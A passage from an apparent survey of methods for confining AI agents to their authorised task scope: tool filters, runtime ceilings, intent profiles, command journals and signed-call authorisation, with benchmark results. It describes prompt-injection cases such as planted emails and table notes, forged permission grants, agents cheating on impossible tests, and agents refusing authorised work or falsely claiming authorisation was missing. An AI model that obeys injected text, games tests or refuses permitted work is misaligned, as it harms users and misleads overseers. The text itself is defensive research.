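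ChainCaps would stop this disclosure if the record's budget excluded GitHub, however the model interpreted the user's request. It would also stop a user who wanted to publish the record, until somebody issued a token. ToolGuardian has the same problem with its exceptions, because somebody has to decide when one applies, and that requires knowing what the user wants from the task.

A flow policy is still useful even though it doesn't define the authorised scope. A company may want to keep salaries off the web whatever an employee asks for, and software can enforce that without interpreting any request. The policy also limits the damage when the model misreads a request. ToolFence adds some of the missing detail about the task by binding arguments to their sources, but its permissions still come from a model's reading of the request.

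## Choosing the permitted functions afresh for each task

A flow policy applies the same rules to every request. Another approach chooses the permitted functions separately for each request. Before the agent opens any email, web page or document, a language model reads the request and lists the functions the task needs. The runtime then blocks all other functions until the task is finished.

Suppose an agent can read, send and delete email, and its user writes "summarise my emails". The model makes a list of permitted functions for this task, containing only the one for reading mail. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent tries to follow it. The runtime blocks the call because `send_email` is not on the list. The email could not add the function, because the model had finished the list before the agent read the message. If the user then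 asks for a reply to a supplier, the model makes a new list that includes `send_email`.

This brings least privilege closer for a program whose job changes with each request.

### The AgentDojo experiment

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 as one of four defences for an agent running on GPT-4o, calling it a "tool filter". The filter reduced the share of AgentDojo's cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal from nearly half to 7.5%. A program that scanned each function's output for injections achieved a similar rate, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

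The filter worked well because many of the benchmark's users only want to read something, while its attackers want to send, pay or change something. In 17% of cases, the functions needed for the task are also enough for the attack, so a list of permitted functions can't stop it. If attacks succeeded about as often in those cases as they did without the filter, and never in the others, the overall rate would be about 8%. The measured rate was 7.5%, which suggests that the filter stopped most of the attacks that such a list can stop.

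The filter also fails when the agent's next step depends on the result of an earlier call, because the model cannot plan the list in advance. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Alice might want a payment, a calendar entry or a message to a colleague, but the model has to select the functions before the email is opened. If it selects only a few, the agent will probably be unable to do the task, while selecting many lets an attacker who has planted an instruction in the same email use any of them.

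Even a well-chosen list of functions doesn't prevent a hotel listing from biasing the agent's recommendation. A dormant instruction can also take effect during a later task whose list includes the function it needs.

### Later tests of the filter

The 2024 result came from a single model. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the filter on three models as a baseline for the defence it proposes. The attack figures below are averages over four kinds of injection.

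| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no filter | Ordinary tasks completed, filter | Attacks that succeeded, no filter | Attacks that succeeded, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 66.0% | 16.1% | 2.3% |
| o3-mini | 57.7% | 4.1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 4.1% | 28.5% | 0% |

The two zeros are not useful as security results because, with o3-mini and Llama, the filter blocked nearly every function and the agent could complete only four of the benchmark's 97 tasks. GPT-4o did much better, and the success rate of the most effective of the four attacks fell from 51.0% to 6.5%, close to the 2024 figure. But the filter still stopped GPT-4o from completing about a sixth of the tasks it could otherwise do.

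So how much damage the method does depends heavily on which model makes the list. The filter competed with Zhu and colleagues' own system, so they had little reason to adapt it to each model. A better-worded selection step might have done less damage.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, tested the filter against an automated search for injections that work, which is harder to withstand than a fixed set of attacks. They used GPT-4.1 and a random third of AgentDojo's tasks. Without attacks, the agent completed 81.7% of tasks with the filter and 85.0% without it, so GPT-4.1 could make usable lists of functions. The search achieved 69.7% of the attackers' goals without the filter and 17.4% with it.

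Another defence in the same test repeated the user's request to the model after every function call. Against a simpler method of attack, it did almost as well as the filter, cutting the success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, compared with 12.8% for the filter. Against the automated search, it barely helped, and attacks still succeeded 65.2% of the time. A reminder works only if the model follows it, and a more persuasive injection can stop it from doing so. The filter lost much less of its effect because the runtime blocks unlisted functions however persuasive the injection is.

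Zhang and colleagues also added the filter to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, running on a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The user asked the agent to fix a reported bug and then run a security scan, using a scanning function that the attacker controlled. The search achieved nine of ten attack goals without the filter and five with it. The agent produced a patch every time, with or without the filter.

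The drop from nine to five is useful but weaker than the one in AgentDojo. Coding is hard for the filter because fixing a bug requires functions that read and change files, and often a shell. Gemini CLI confined many of its functions to one project folder, but not its shell. The trial covered only one user request and ten goals, which is too few to show how much the filter helps coding agents in general.

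These tests measured whether attackers got what they wanted, not whether the lists matched the requests. That match matters even without an attacker, because OverAct found that agents tend to use whatever unneeded functions a list contains.

### Conseca's contextual policies

The filter outputs only a list of function names, so it cannot distinguish a payment to Bob from a payment to someone else. Several later systems derive other kinds of limits, but only some of these limits depend on the user's request.

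Conseca's designers argue that rules written in advance cannot cover every context, so they are too strict in some situations and too loose in others. Conseca therefore has a language model write a policy when each task arrives, from the user's request and context that the developer trusts. A separate planning model reads everything, including untrusted content, and proposes actions. Ordinary software checks each action against the policy before it runs.

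This resembles Progent's first policy, which a model also writes from the request before any untrusted text arrives. The main difference is that Progent can revise its policy during the task.

Conseca checks each action separately and, as its designers acknowledge, does not examine sequences, so it can miss a disclosure made through two calls that are each permitted. A planning model under an attacker's influence might also predict what the policy will allow and propose only those steps.

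### Permission hierarchies and task-to-scope matching

According to Zabolotnii, MiniScope derives permission hierarchies automatically, so that least privilege does not depend on handwritten policies. In a permission hierarchy, a broad permission such as managing a mailbox contains narrower ones such as reading it. A system can use this structure to search for the narrowest permission that covers the calls a task needs.

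Zabolotnii thinks MiniScope and Progent both give a real guarantee at the point where the agent calls a function, because deterministic software checks the call. But the software doesn't check whether the information behind the call is current, as in the medication example, or whether anyone is available for the human review that the policy assumes.

Semantic task-to-scope matching moves the decision to the authorisation server, the system that issues OAuth tokens. The server receives a description of the agent's task and the scopes the agent requests, and a model judges which of those scopes fit the task. The token carries only the matching scopes, and the service that holds the data enforces them. An agent asked to summarise mail would receive `gmail.readonly` but not `gmail.send`, even if it had requested both.

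The permissions granted can't be narrower than the scopes the service offers, so even the best-matched scope for emailing the Q3 summary to a manager lets the agent email anyone. The server's model, like the agent's, can also misjudge whether a scope fits the task.

### KAIJU's ceilings

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, keep the model out of the decision. Their runtime checks every call against four values, and a different party controls each:

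- Scope is the list of permitted functions, which comes from the organisation's policy. The policy can also cap how serious an action a particular function may take.
- Intent is a ceiling for the current task, set by whoever or whatever started it. A routine scheduled job gets 0 (observe), a human operator gets 1 (operate), and an explicit override gets 2.
- Impact is a rating from the function's author, with 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. It can depend on the arguments.
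- Clearance is a yes or no from an outside service that knows the organisation's own rules, such as where a drone may fly. If the service does not answer, the runtime refuses the call.

A call to function *t* with arguments *p*, on behalf of user *u*, goes ahead only if

*t* ∈ *S*, *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(*σ*, *c*), and *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow

where *S* is the list of permitted functions, *I* is the impact, *σ* is the task's ceiling, *c* is any cap on that function, and *C* is the clearance service's answer.

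In KAIJU's example, a user at level 1 asks the agent to delete a temporary file. Deleting has an impact of 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so the runtime refuses the call even though the user asked for exactly this deletion. "Intent" in KAIJU therefore means how much authority the source of the request has, not what the request says or what a model takes it to mean. Rewording the request at the same level would not change the result. Conversely, if a bank's function rates every transfer as 1, an operator's agent may transfer money to the wrong Bob unless the clearance service blocks it.

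When KAIJU blocks a call, the model receives only a generic error. Guerin and Guerin see this as an advantage over systems such as Progent, which report blocked calls to the agent and so let it probe the policy's limits. But KAIJU treats a blocked call like any other failure and tries different arguments or another function. Each new attempt must pass the same checks, but the agent may still find a permitted route to a result the policy was meant to prevent, without any indication that it had reached a limit.

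KAIJU also gives the agent no way to ask the user a question during a task. Guerin and Guerin count this as a strength because, in their tests, a conventional agent gave up and asked for permission to install missing software, while KAIJU found another way to the answer. For someone worried about overreach, though, the conventional agent behaved better because it asked.

KAIJU's tests measured speed and task completion, and included no attacks. On 40 queries, its fastest mode beat a conventional agent on all but the simplest. On 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, another mode answered 15.7% correctly, compared with 12.6% for the conventional agent. The case for KAIJU's security therefore rests on its design. The design is sound against hostile text, because nothing the model reads can raise the ceiling. Its weakest part is again the shell, because KAIJU rates a command's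 impact by matching patterns in the command's text.

### The circularity objection

Guerin and Guerin prevent the model from setting the ceiling because they think letting it do so would amount to "asking the model to approve its own actions". This is the main objection to the tool filter and every other method in which a model writes the limits.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up my inbox", wanting messages sorted into folders. If the model takes this to include deleting old messages, it will add the deletion function to the permitted list and then call it. The runtime will allow the call, because the list and the call come from the same misreading. A model under an attacker's influence could likewise list whatever functions the attack needs. Zabolotnii makes the more general point that once a learned component can authorise actions, the system can no longer fail safely when that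 component is wrong. A model's judgement should therefore be treated as evidence that can reduce an agent's authority, never as permission to act.

The filter is still useful despite this objection. A model that misreads "clean up my inbox" is unlikely to put bank transfers on the list, so the list still limits what an attacker can do afterwards. But the objection does refute the idea that such a list keeps the agent within what the user meant. Designers have four main replies, and each works better against manipulation than against misreading.

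#### Using only trusted text

If the model writes the limits before it reads any outside content, an injection in an email or web page cannot affect them. There is good evidence for this approach. The tool filter works this way, and most of Progent's protection came from its first policy.

Deciding which text to trust is difficult. The model that lists the permitted functions also has to read their descriptions, so a malicious description can reach it before any email does, unless somebody has reviewed the catalogue, as ToolFence requires. The user's own message can also contain an attacker's words, as with the "new landlord" in ToolFence's tests. And if the user's request is ambiguous, trusting it doesn't make its meaning clearer.

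#### Using a separate model

Conseca uses one model to plan and another to write the policy. This separation helps if the planner reads untrusted content and the policy-writing model does not, because an attacker then has no direct way to influence the policy. If both read that content, the same kind of attack can target either model.

Separation helps less with honest mistakes, because two models can misunderstand an instruction in the same way. In the OverAct tests, different models tended to add the same unneeded functions, and Karunanithi found that models' errors in declaring where data may go were correlated across sources. A second model may notice a slip by the first, but it has no more information about what this user meant by "clean up".

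#### Narrowing without widening

The system can also let the model tighten the limits during a task but never loosen them. Surapani and colleagues describe the same principle for agents that delegate work to one another. In a well-designed system, they say, authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. Progent applies the principle too, except that a policy allowing new calls can take effect after someone approves it.

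Under this rule, hostile text that reaches the model halfway through a task cannot by itself give the agent new permissions. It can only tighten the limits, at worst so far that the work stops. But the rule assumes that the first list was right. If that list wrongly included deletion, the function stays available unless the model detects its own mistake and removes it. If the list was too short, as it must often be with Alice's to-do list, someone has to approve any addition, and the protection then depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

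#### Choosing from permissions approved in advance

*Lingering Authority* (2026) introduces PORTICO, a system for coding agents that lets a model choose among permissions but not create new ones. Each task has a contract that states which files and commands the agent may use from the start and which it may request later.

In the example, the agent has to carry a timeout change from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. The contract lists the second file as available on request. When the agent reaches the step that needs this file and asks for it, PORTICO grants access, then withdraws it once the step is complete. The project folder also contains a packaging note that looks relevant, but the contract does not list it, so PORTICO refuses access however the agent justifies the request.

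PORTICO also deals with permissions that outlive their purpose, which *Lingering Authority* calls "lingering authority". A list of permitted functions chosen once per task stays in force until the task ends, even if the agent needs one of them only briefly near the beginning. Withdrawing a permission once it has served its purpose leaves less for an injection to exploit later in the same run.

With a fixed menu, an agent that misreads the request can at worst pick the wrong item, which is a real gain if a careful person wrote the menu. For a recurring job such as a nightly test run, a developer can write the contract once. For a request the user has just typed, the likely author is a model, so the limits themselves depend on a model's reading of the request, already when the contract is written. KAIJU avoids this completely by using levels that people fix in advance, but those levels take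 no account of the particular task.

### How well models infer the boundary

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model gets the limits wrong when nobody is misleading it. In this test of "permission-boundary inference", a model receives a task and a description of the computer on which the task will run, and has to state which files the agent may read, write or execute.

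This limit is finer than a list of functions, and it suits coding agents better because a sandbox can enforce it even on shell commands. The AuthBench benchmark has 120 realistic terminal tasks. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the agent can still do the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

Yan and colleagues found that leading models often left out permissions that some step of the task required, while also granting access that the task never used or that exposed sensitive files. For example, a policy might omit a settings file that the test program has to read, yet include the folder that holds the user's access keys. A developer could use a suitable instruction to correct a model that was only too cautious or only too generous. But telling a model that makes both errors to be stricter could remove the keys while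 making further omissions more likely.

Zabolotnii takes this as evidence that an agent's authority is not simply a matter of more or less. The finding also affects how to interpret the earlier tests of the tool filter. With o3-mini and Llama, the visible failure was that the lists were too short, but a short list can still contain the wrong entries.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. As models reasoned for longer, each became more consistent in its own kind of failure, writing either a broad policy that exposed too much or a tight one that broke the task. Similarly, agents in AuthorizationBench overreached about equally often at low and high reasoning effort.

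Yan and colleagues attribute the errors to making the model find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. They instead have the model first simulate the task step by step and list everything it might need. It then checks each entry in turn for whether the task really calls for it and how sensitive it is. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models whose policies had been too tight, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. OverAct's SelfAudit likewise gained most of its benefit from its removal step.

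The improvement weakens the circularity objection in practice, because a model that reviews its own list can catch some of its mistakes. But the review still relies on the same request, and a file-level policy can't limit which records the agent changes within a file. If records 123 and 124 are in one file that the agent may edit, the agent can still delete the wrong one even when the list and the review are both correct.

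## Scope statements that a model reads and judges by

Permissions on functions and files cannot express everything a user wants, so another approach is to write the scope in words and have a model judge whether each action fits. This scope statement might describe what the agent is for, who wrote the document the agent is reading, or why the agent is about to run a command. The statement does not block actions itself, so if the model wrongly approves one, the runtime still executes the call.

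| Statement | Who writes it | Who reads it | If the reader ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tags and a list of granted scopes | The runtime | The agent | The call goes ahead |
| Instructions to stay within the request's scope | The developer, though the agent works out the scope | The agent | The call goes ahead |
| A profile of the agent's purpose | A model, from the organisation's and developer's documents | A monitoring model, or the agent | Nobody gets a warning, or the call goes ahead |
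| A reason for each command | The agent | A checking program and a human reviewer | The misconduct stays in the record unnoticed |

### Telling the agent what it may do

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents comply when the runtime tells them exactly what they may do. Many agents never get this information. Siu and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three related runtimes and found that none gives the model either a reliable identifier for the sender of a message or a list of what the sender may do.

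The benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. Both halves of a pair contain the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse it in the other. In one pair, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. In one half, the runtime's tag above the memo lists the firm's head of strategy as the verified author. In the other, it lists an outsider whose identity the runtime could not verify. Other pairs change what the session permits, with the request coming either directly from the user or from a trusted colleague's document. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

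In April and May 2026, Siu and colleagues ran ten models under four conditions. The model received no authorisation information, a source tag on each document, a list of granted scopes (such as reading one client's file or posting to one Slack channel), or both the tags and the list.

| Information given to the model | Pairs passed | Authorised requests carried out | Unauthorised requests refused |
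|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 61.0% | 40.1% |
| Source tags | 20.1% | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| Granted scopes | 45.9% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| Both | 49.3% | 62.9% | 85.6% |

Without the information, the two halves of a pair look identical to the model, so the 5.8% reflects only random variation in its output. The information made models much better at refusing what they should refuse, but it made almost no difference to how often they carried out authorised requests, more than a third of which they still failed.

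The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Authorised requests carried out, no information | Authorised requests carried out, both kinds | Pairs passed, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 69.6% | 65.9% | 59.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.1% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.7% | 57.0% | 56.3% |
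| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.9% | 60.0% | 52.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 74.8% | 73.3% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 71.1% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.5% | 78.5% | 17.0% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of pairs in which the model carried out both requests, including the one it should have refused. Grok 4.20 did this in more than 60% of pairs. GPT-5.4 never did, but it carried out only a third of the requests it was allowed to.

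Siu and colleagues had a language model classify 500 of the failures on authorised requests. In 22%, the agent refused because the data was sensitive, with remarks such as "this is HR data", although the session permitted the action. In another 12%, it wrongly said an authorisation was missing. In the rest, the agent failed for other reasons, such as confusion about the task, or gave no clear reason. When agents had the list of scopes as well as the source tags, refusals over sensitive data made up 18% of failures instead of 27%, but false claims of missing authorisation made up 15% instead of 4%.

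The test's five-turn limit accounted for about 15% of the failures by agents that had both kinds of information. When the runs that reached this limit are excluded, the agents carried out 66.7% of authorised requests. Siu and colleagues calculated that even if software had blocked every unauthorised call, the agents would have passed only 63% of pairs, because the software could not add calls that the model did not make.

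### Telling the agent to work out its own limits

A developer without a list of scopes can instruct the agent to define the limits itself. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on five models with 600 invented attacks. The agent had to restate the request's goal and list the kinds of function the request allowed. Before each action, it had to check that the action served the goal, stayed within that list, disclosed nothing protected and saved no hostile instruction to memory.

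The models' answers went along with the attacker's goal in 28.0% of cases without added instructions and 9.1% with them. The smallest drop was for Claude Opus 4.7, from 9.0% to 5.8%, and the largest was for Kimi K2.5, from 44.2% to 17.0%.

Little of this improvement came from the scope instructions. They were added last to a prompt that already had rules on whose instructions take priority and how to handle protected data and memory. Those rules alone had brought the rate down to 10.8%, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the scope steps added. A much longer prompt, which also told the agent to define a "permitted tool scope" for each request, had a rate of 9.2%. When Tian and colleagues padded the shorter prompt to the same length with meaningless filler, the rate was 8.0%.

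Tian and colleagues also ran the attacks in a sandbox and counted the harmful outcomes. There were 124 in 3,000 runs without added instructions and 76 with the scope instructions. A short reminder before and after the user's message, with no scope procedure, also resulted in 76. They conclude that deployed systems still need permissions that the runtime enforces.

Most of these cases involve an attacker, so they provide little evidence about honest overreach. The most relevant are the 100 ambiguous requests that could lead a model to make an unsafe guess, where the models failed only 9.0% of the time even without added instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested honest overreach more directly with OverAct and found that having agents restate the request did not reduce unneeded calls.

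### A profile of what the agent is for

The agent need not be the only judge of its own scope. Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a paper from Microsoft, give a separate model a written description of the agent's job, which they call an Intent Profile. A model writes the profile once for each agent from three sources:

- the organisation's policies, such as its compliance rules
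- the role the agent fills, with its responsibilities and limits
- the developer's configuration, including the agent's instructions and functions

If the sources conflict, the organisation's policies override the role, and the role overrides the developer's configuration. A lower source can fill in details but cannot permit what a higher one forbids. The finished profile covers the agent's purpose, the tasks it may perform, how it may use its functions and data, and what it must refuse or pass to a person.

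The monitoring model uses the profile to sort each interaction into one of four classes. An interaction is malicious if it has an explicit attack goal, such as extracting secrets. Otherwise it is benign if it fits the profile. If it doesn't fit, it is abusive when someone is deliberately trying to use the agent for another purpose, and out of scope otherwise. The same request can fall into different classes for different agents. For example, a request to analyse the text of an injection attack would be benign for a security agent and out of scope for a travel planner.

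Copty and colleagues tested this on 887 artificial interactions with 35 agents. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of a class's cases it finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. Average F1 across the four classes was 43% with the interaction alone, 45% with the original policies and configuration added, and 79% with the profile added instead. For out-of-scope requests, F1 rose from 8% with the original documents to 76% with the profile. Without the profile, the classifier labelled most of these requests benign.

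The size of the gain is surprising, because the profile contains no information that the documents lack. Organising the information evidently helped this classifier, but the benchmark may exaggerate the benefit. Copty and colleagues define the four classes in terms of the profile, which may have favoured the classifier that received one. They also used short summaries written by a language model, whereas a real company's policies are scattered over many documents and may be incomplete.

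A second test used more than 10,000 recorded runs of AgentDojo, where the state of the simulated accounts shows whether an attack worked. Given a successful attack and another run, each picked at random, the monitor would score the attack as more suspicious 94.9% of the time with the profile and 89.7% with the raw configuration. The figure for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, was 90.9%. At a fixed cut-off, however, only 75.9% of the profile monitor's alarms were correct, compared with 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's. The monitor also judged runs that had already finished, so it could not stop the attacks it detected.

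Copty and colleagues also wrote the profile into the agent's own instructions. In simulated responses, the share of requests handled correctly, averaged over the four classes, rose from 69% to 83%. The share of legitimate requests that the agent completed fell from 97% to 94%. (Another of their methods uses the profile to rewrite or block input before the agent reads it, which goes beyond informing a model's judgement.)

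The profile leaves out what the current user wants, because a user may be mistaken or hostile. It therefore describes what the deployment allows, not the authorised scope of a task. If an inbox agent's profile includes deleting mail, deleting Emily's promotional emails fits the profile, even though she asked only for suggestions. A monitor such as AlignmentCheck starts from the user's request, but it has to interpret what the user meant.

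### Making the agent give its reasons

Coding agents pose a further problem, since a shell command may not reveal what the agent is trying to do. Suppose an agent that has to make failing tests pass runs a command that disables one line of a test file. It may be looking for the fault or removing a check that its code cannot satisfy. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a runtime that blocks a shell command until the agent has stated the kind of action and the reason for it.

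The agent labels a command as one of seven kinds. Three are read-only: gathering information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are preparing the environment, making a lasting change, undoing an earlier change and cleaning up temporary files. The agent also writes a reason of at least 20 characters. The runtime then executes the command, compares the files before and after, and saves the agent's statement beside the observed effects in a journal that the agent cannot edit. If the agent called a command read-only and a file changed, the runtime records a contradiction. It also flags any change to files the operator marked as protected.

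Bobadilla and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass these tests only by cheating, so an honest one should report the fault. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. The journal exposed 44 of these, in each case because the agent described the cheat in its reasons. One agent said it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values". The comparison with observed effects found contradictions in only three runs, all of which the agents' reasons had already exposed.

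Comparing statements with effects did so little partly because the agents made most of their edits with separate file functions. These take a reason but not a kind of action, so there was no stated kind to compare with the effect. In the five cheating runs that stayed hidden, the reasons were vague or incomplete. In some, the agent said only that a test was wrong, without mentioning that it was about to change the test.

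A reviewer might catch less than 90% of cheating despite the 90% exposure rate, because the reviewer would have to find the cheating steps among all the others. The researchers had already located those steps before two people read the reasons for them. If an agent learned that its reasons were getting it caught, it might also write blander ones.

Such a journal can reveal a false description and help an investigator reconstruct what the agent did. In the mode used for the test, it cannot prevent damage, such as the deletion of the only copy of a backup, because the runtime checks for contradictions only after the command has run. A stricter mode refuses a command if the agent calls it read-only but its text contains an editing operation. The agent can still make the same change by describing it honestly.

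The journal also does not compare the action with what the user wanted. An agent that mistakes record 124 for the duplicate and deletes it will declare a lasting change and give "delete the duplicate record" as its reason. The effects match the declaration, so the runtime finds no contradiction.

### A declared purpose in a product

Databricks, a data and AI company, describes a version of this idea in Omnigent, open-source software for agents that is still in alpha. In *Permission isn't purpose*, Sinha and Zaharia give the example of an agent that checks the quality of a data table and posts a summary to a dashboard. The agent can also grant people access to tables, which it needs to do for other jobs. A note planted in the customer table contains a request to give an outside auditor access. According to Databricks, the agent granted the access when it had no declared purpose.

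In the protected version, a person describes the purpose of the session in ordinary language, the agent turns this into a policy, and the person approves it. The policy allows the agent to read the table, requires approval before it posts to the dashboard, and forbids it to grant access. When the company repeated the attack, Omnigent blocked the grant and the agent finished the job. The agent cannot remove or loosen the policy, even if an injection leads it to try.

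This case is borderline because the declaration does block calls. A model's judgement matters only while the agent drafts the policy. After that, everything depends on whether the person notices a mistake in the draft. The company reports one successful demonstration and no failure rates. In that example, the policy works much like a list of permitted functions chosen for the session, with a third option of asking someone. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge the same limit: "Intent constrains which actions run, not what flows through the allowed ones." The agent could still include customers' private details in the dashboard summary, and only the person approving the post could stop it.

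### When to rely on a model's judgement

A model's judgement is most useful where nobody could have written an adequate rule beforehand. A company is unlikely to list every request outside a travel planner's job, but a model with a profile can recognise many of them. In SudoBench, no access list can determine whether a call resulted from a verified colleague's memo or an outsider's, because software would have to track how each document influenced the model. Until runtimes can do that, a source tag is the best information available. Source tags raised the share of these pairs that agents passed from 6.2% to 49.6%.

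The case for relying on a model's judgement is much weaker where an exact rule exists. In SudoBench's other pairs, the right answer could be looked up in a list of permissions. A few lines of code would have blocked every unauthorised call, but the models, which were given the list, passed only about half of these pairs. Newer models may well do better, though they would have to be nearly perfect to match a deterministic check.

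An attacker can also forge a scope statement. Siu and colleagues told ten models that only source tags and grants of permission from the runtime counted, then placed false ones inside documents. The models followed the forgeries in 25 of 300 runs. Six models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants and MiniMax M2.7 accepted 6 of 15. The forgeries were simple, and Siu and colleagues expect more careful ones to succeed more often.

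A model's reading of a scope statement is therefore a reasonable basis for stopping an action or asking the user about it, but a poor basis for permitting something that a rule would forbid. Even with this limited use, a model as cautious as GPT-5.4 was in SudoBench would stop or ask about much of the work that the user had authorised.

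## Scope statements that software enforces

Software can enforce a scope statement without consulting a model if the statement consists of values that a program can compare with a function call. For example, a runtime can check a call against a record that gives the function as `transfer`, the recipient as a particular account number, the amount as 100 and the number of uses as one, with the same result every time. It can't directly check a sentence such as "Transfer 100 dollars to Bob". Published systems translate such sentences into records in different ways, but in all of them a model or a person at some point decides what the words mean.

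### When a researcher writes the scope

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested enforcement with scopes supplied by hand. Each of the 128 scenarios, which involved files, calendars, mail or payments, came with a reviewed list of permitted actions and the resources they could be used on. In the introductory example, a user asks for a summary of `report.txt`, and the agent retrieves text containing an instruction to delete the file. If the model outputs a call to delete it, the model has departed from the task, but the file is deleted only if the service that receives the call carries it out.

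Hagverdiyev measured these two events separately with a method called paired replay. The model reads the hostile text and produces one call. The test software then submits that call under four kinds of authorisation, restoring the files and accounts to the same state each time. One is a broad credential that doesn't limit actions or resources. The other three enforce the task's scope with different technologies. Since the call is identical each time, any difference in outcome must come from the authorisation, not from the model behaving differently between runs.

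Five small open models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the hostile text, and 2,054 of these were outside the scope. With the broad credential, 1,649 of the out-of-scope calls went through. The other 405 failed even with that credential, so their failure can't be attributed to the scope. With each of the three scoped versions, no out-of-scope calls went through, and the service never refused a call that was within the scope.

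Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced boundary should produce zero. The models were equally compromised in every condition, and the scope changed only the consequences. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than current ones, so the number of bad decisions is weak evidence about today's agents. The zero is less sensitive to the choice of model, because the check doesn't depend on why the model made the call.

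Even a correct scope has gaps. It covers actions and resources, so it can't detect every leak through an argument or determine whether an allowed action serves what the user meant. It also doesn't limit how many times an action is repeated. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice without leaving its scope. Refusing a bad call also doesn't complete the user's task. After a refusal, each model had one more decision, and the share of safe next steps ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B. In a small extension to six AgentDojo tasks, the attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and none of 24 with the scoped one, but the agent did what the user wanted in only five runs with the broad credential and six with the scoped one.

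### Deriving the expected call from the task

Outside an experiment, no researcher is available to write the scope for each request. In PAuth, the servers that receive the calls determine the scope instead. Sharma and colleagues, who designed the system, compare it to buying a house through an escrow company. The buyer signs one contract, and the inspector, the lender and the seller each deal with the escrow company as the contract requires, without asking the buyer for separate permission. In PAuth, the contract is the text of the user's task. The user signs it so that the agent can't alter it, and every server involved receives a copy.

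Suppose the user writes "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". Chase's server works out which call it should expect:

1. A language model on the server translates the task into a short program that gets the Citi balance, divides it by four and calls Chase's transfer function. The server never runs this program.
2. Ordinary software extracts the parts of the program that determine the transfer and drops the rest. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice, after a technique that programmers use to isolate the code affecting one variable.
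3. The software turns the slice into rules, and checks each incoming call against them.

The slice can be written as

transfer(from = user's Chase account, to = user's Citi account, amount = Citi balance / 4)

If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase accepts a payment of 100 dollars to the Citi account, but not 101 dollars, or 100 dollars to anyone else. A slice can also contain a condition, such as making the payment only when the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Chase would then accept a payment of exactly 300 dollars if the balance were 1,200 dollars, and no payment if it were 900.

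The server interprets language only in the first step. The translating model has no access to emails, web pages or other outside data, so an injection in that data can't reach it. It also has to write in a restricted form of Python without loops. If it still fails after two retries, the server authorises nothing for that task.

### Proving where a value came from

Chase needs the Citi balance but can't rely on the agent to report it, because the agent may be following an attacker's instructions. Citi therefore returns the balance in what Sharma and colleagues call an envelope, which contains the value, a description of the call that produced it, and Citi's digital signature. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with the payment request. Chase verifies the signature, reads the balance of 400, divides it by four and compares the result with the requested amount. If the agent changes the balance,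 the signature no longer matches.

PAuth sets the formula at the start and fills in the number later, whereas Progent would need a model to rewrite its rule once the balance is known.

The method exposes the text of the task to every participating server, because each server needs it to verify calls. Chase also learns that the payment is a quarter of the Citi balance, so it can calculate the balance. Each server has to run its own translation, at an average cost of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests. The servers also need new software, although a trusted intermediary could perform the checks for a website that hasn't installed it.

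### What the AuthBench results mean

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on their own benchmark, AuthBench, which has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls. (Yan, Weng and colleagues' benchmark of file permissions has the same name.) After replaying the legitimate calls for a task, the researchers changed an amount or a recipient, called a function the task didn't need, or tried to skip a condition. PAuth accepted every ordinary task and blocked every adversarial call, both in AgentDojo's simulated environment and with OpenClaw agents connected to separate servers.

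PAuth "blocks" a call by asking the user whether to allow it, and never refuses one on its own. Hagverdiyev therefore warns against comparing these figures with outright refusals. If an agent tries to pay 301 dollars instead of 300, PAuth asks the user about a 301-dollar payment to the Citi account. This is much more informative than OAuth's question about transfers in general, but a user who says yes without reading it will undo the protection.

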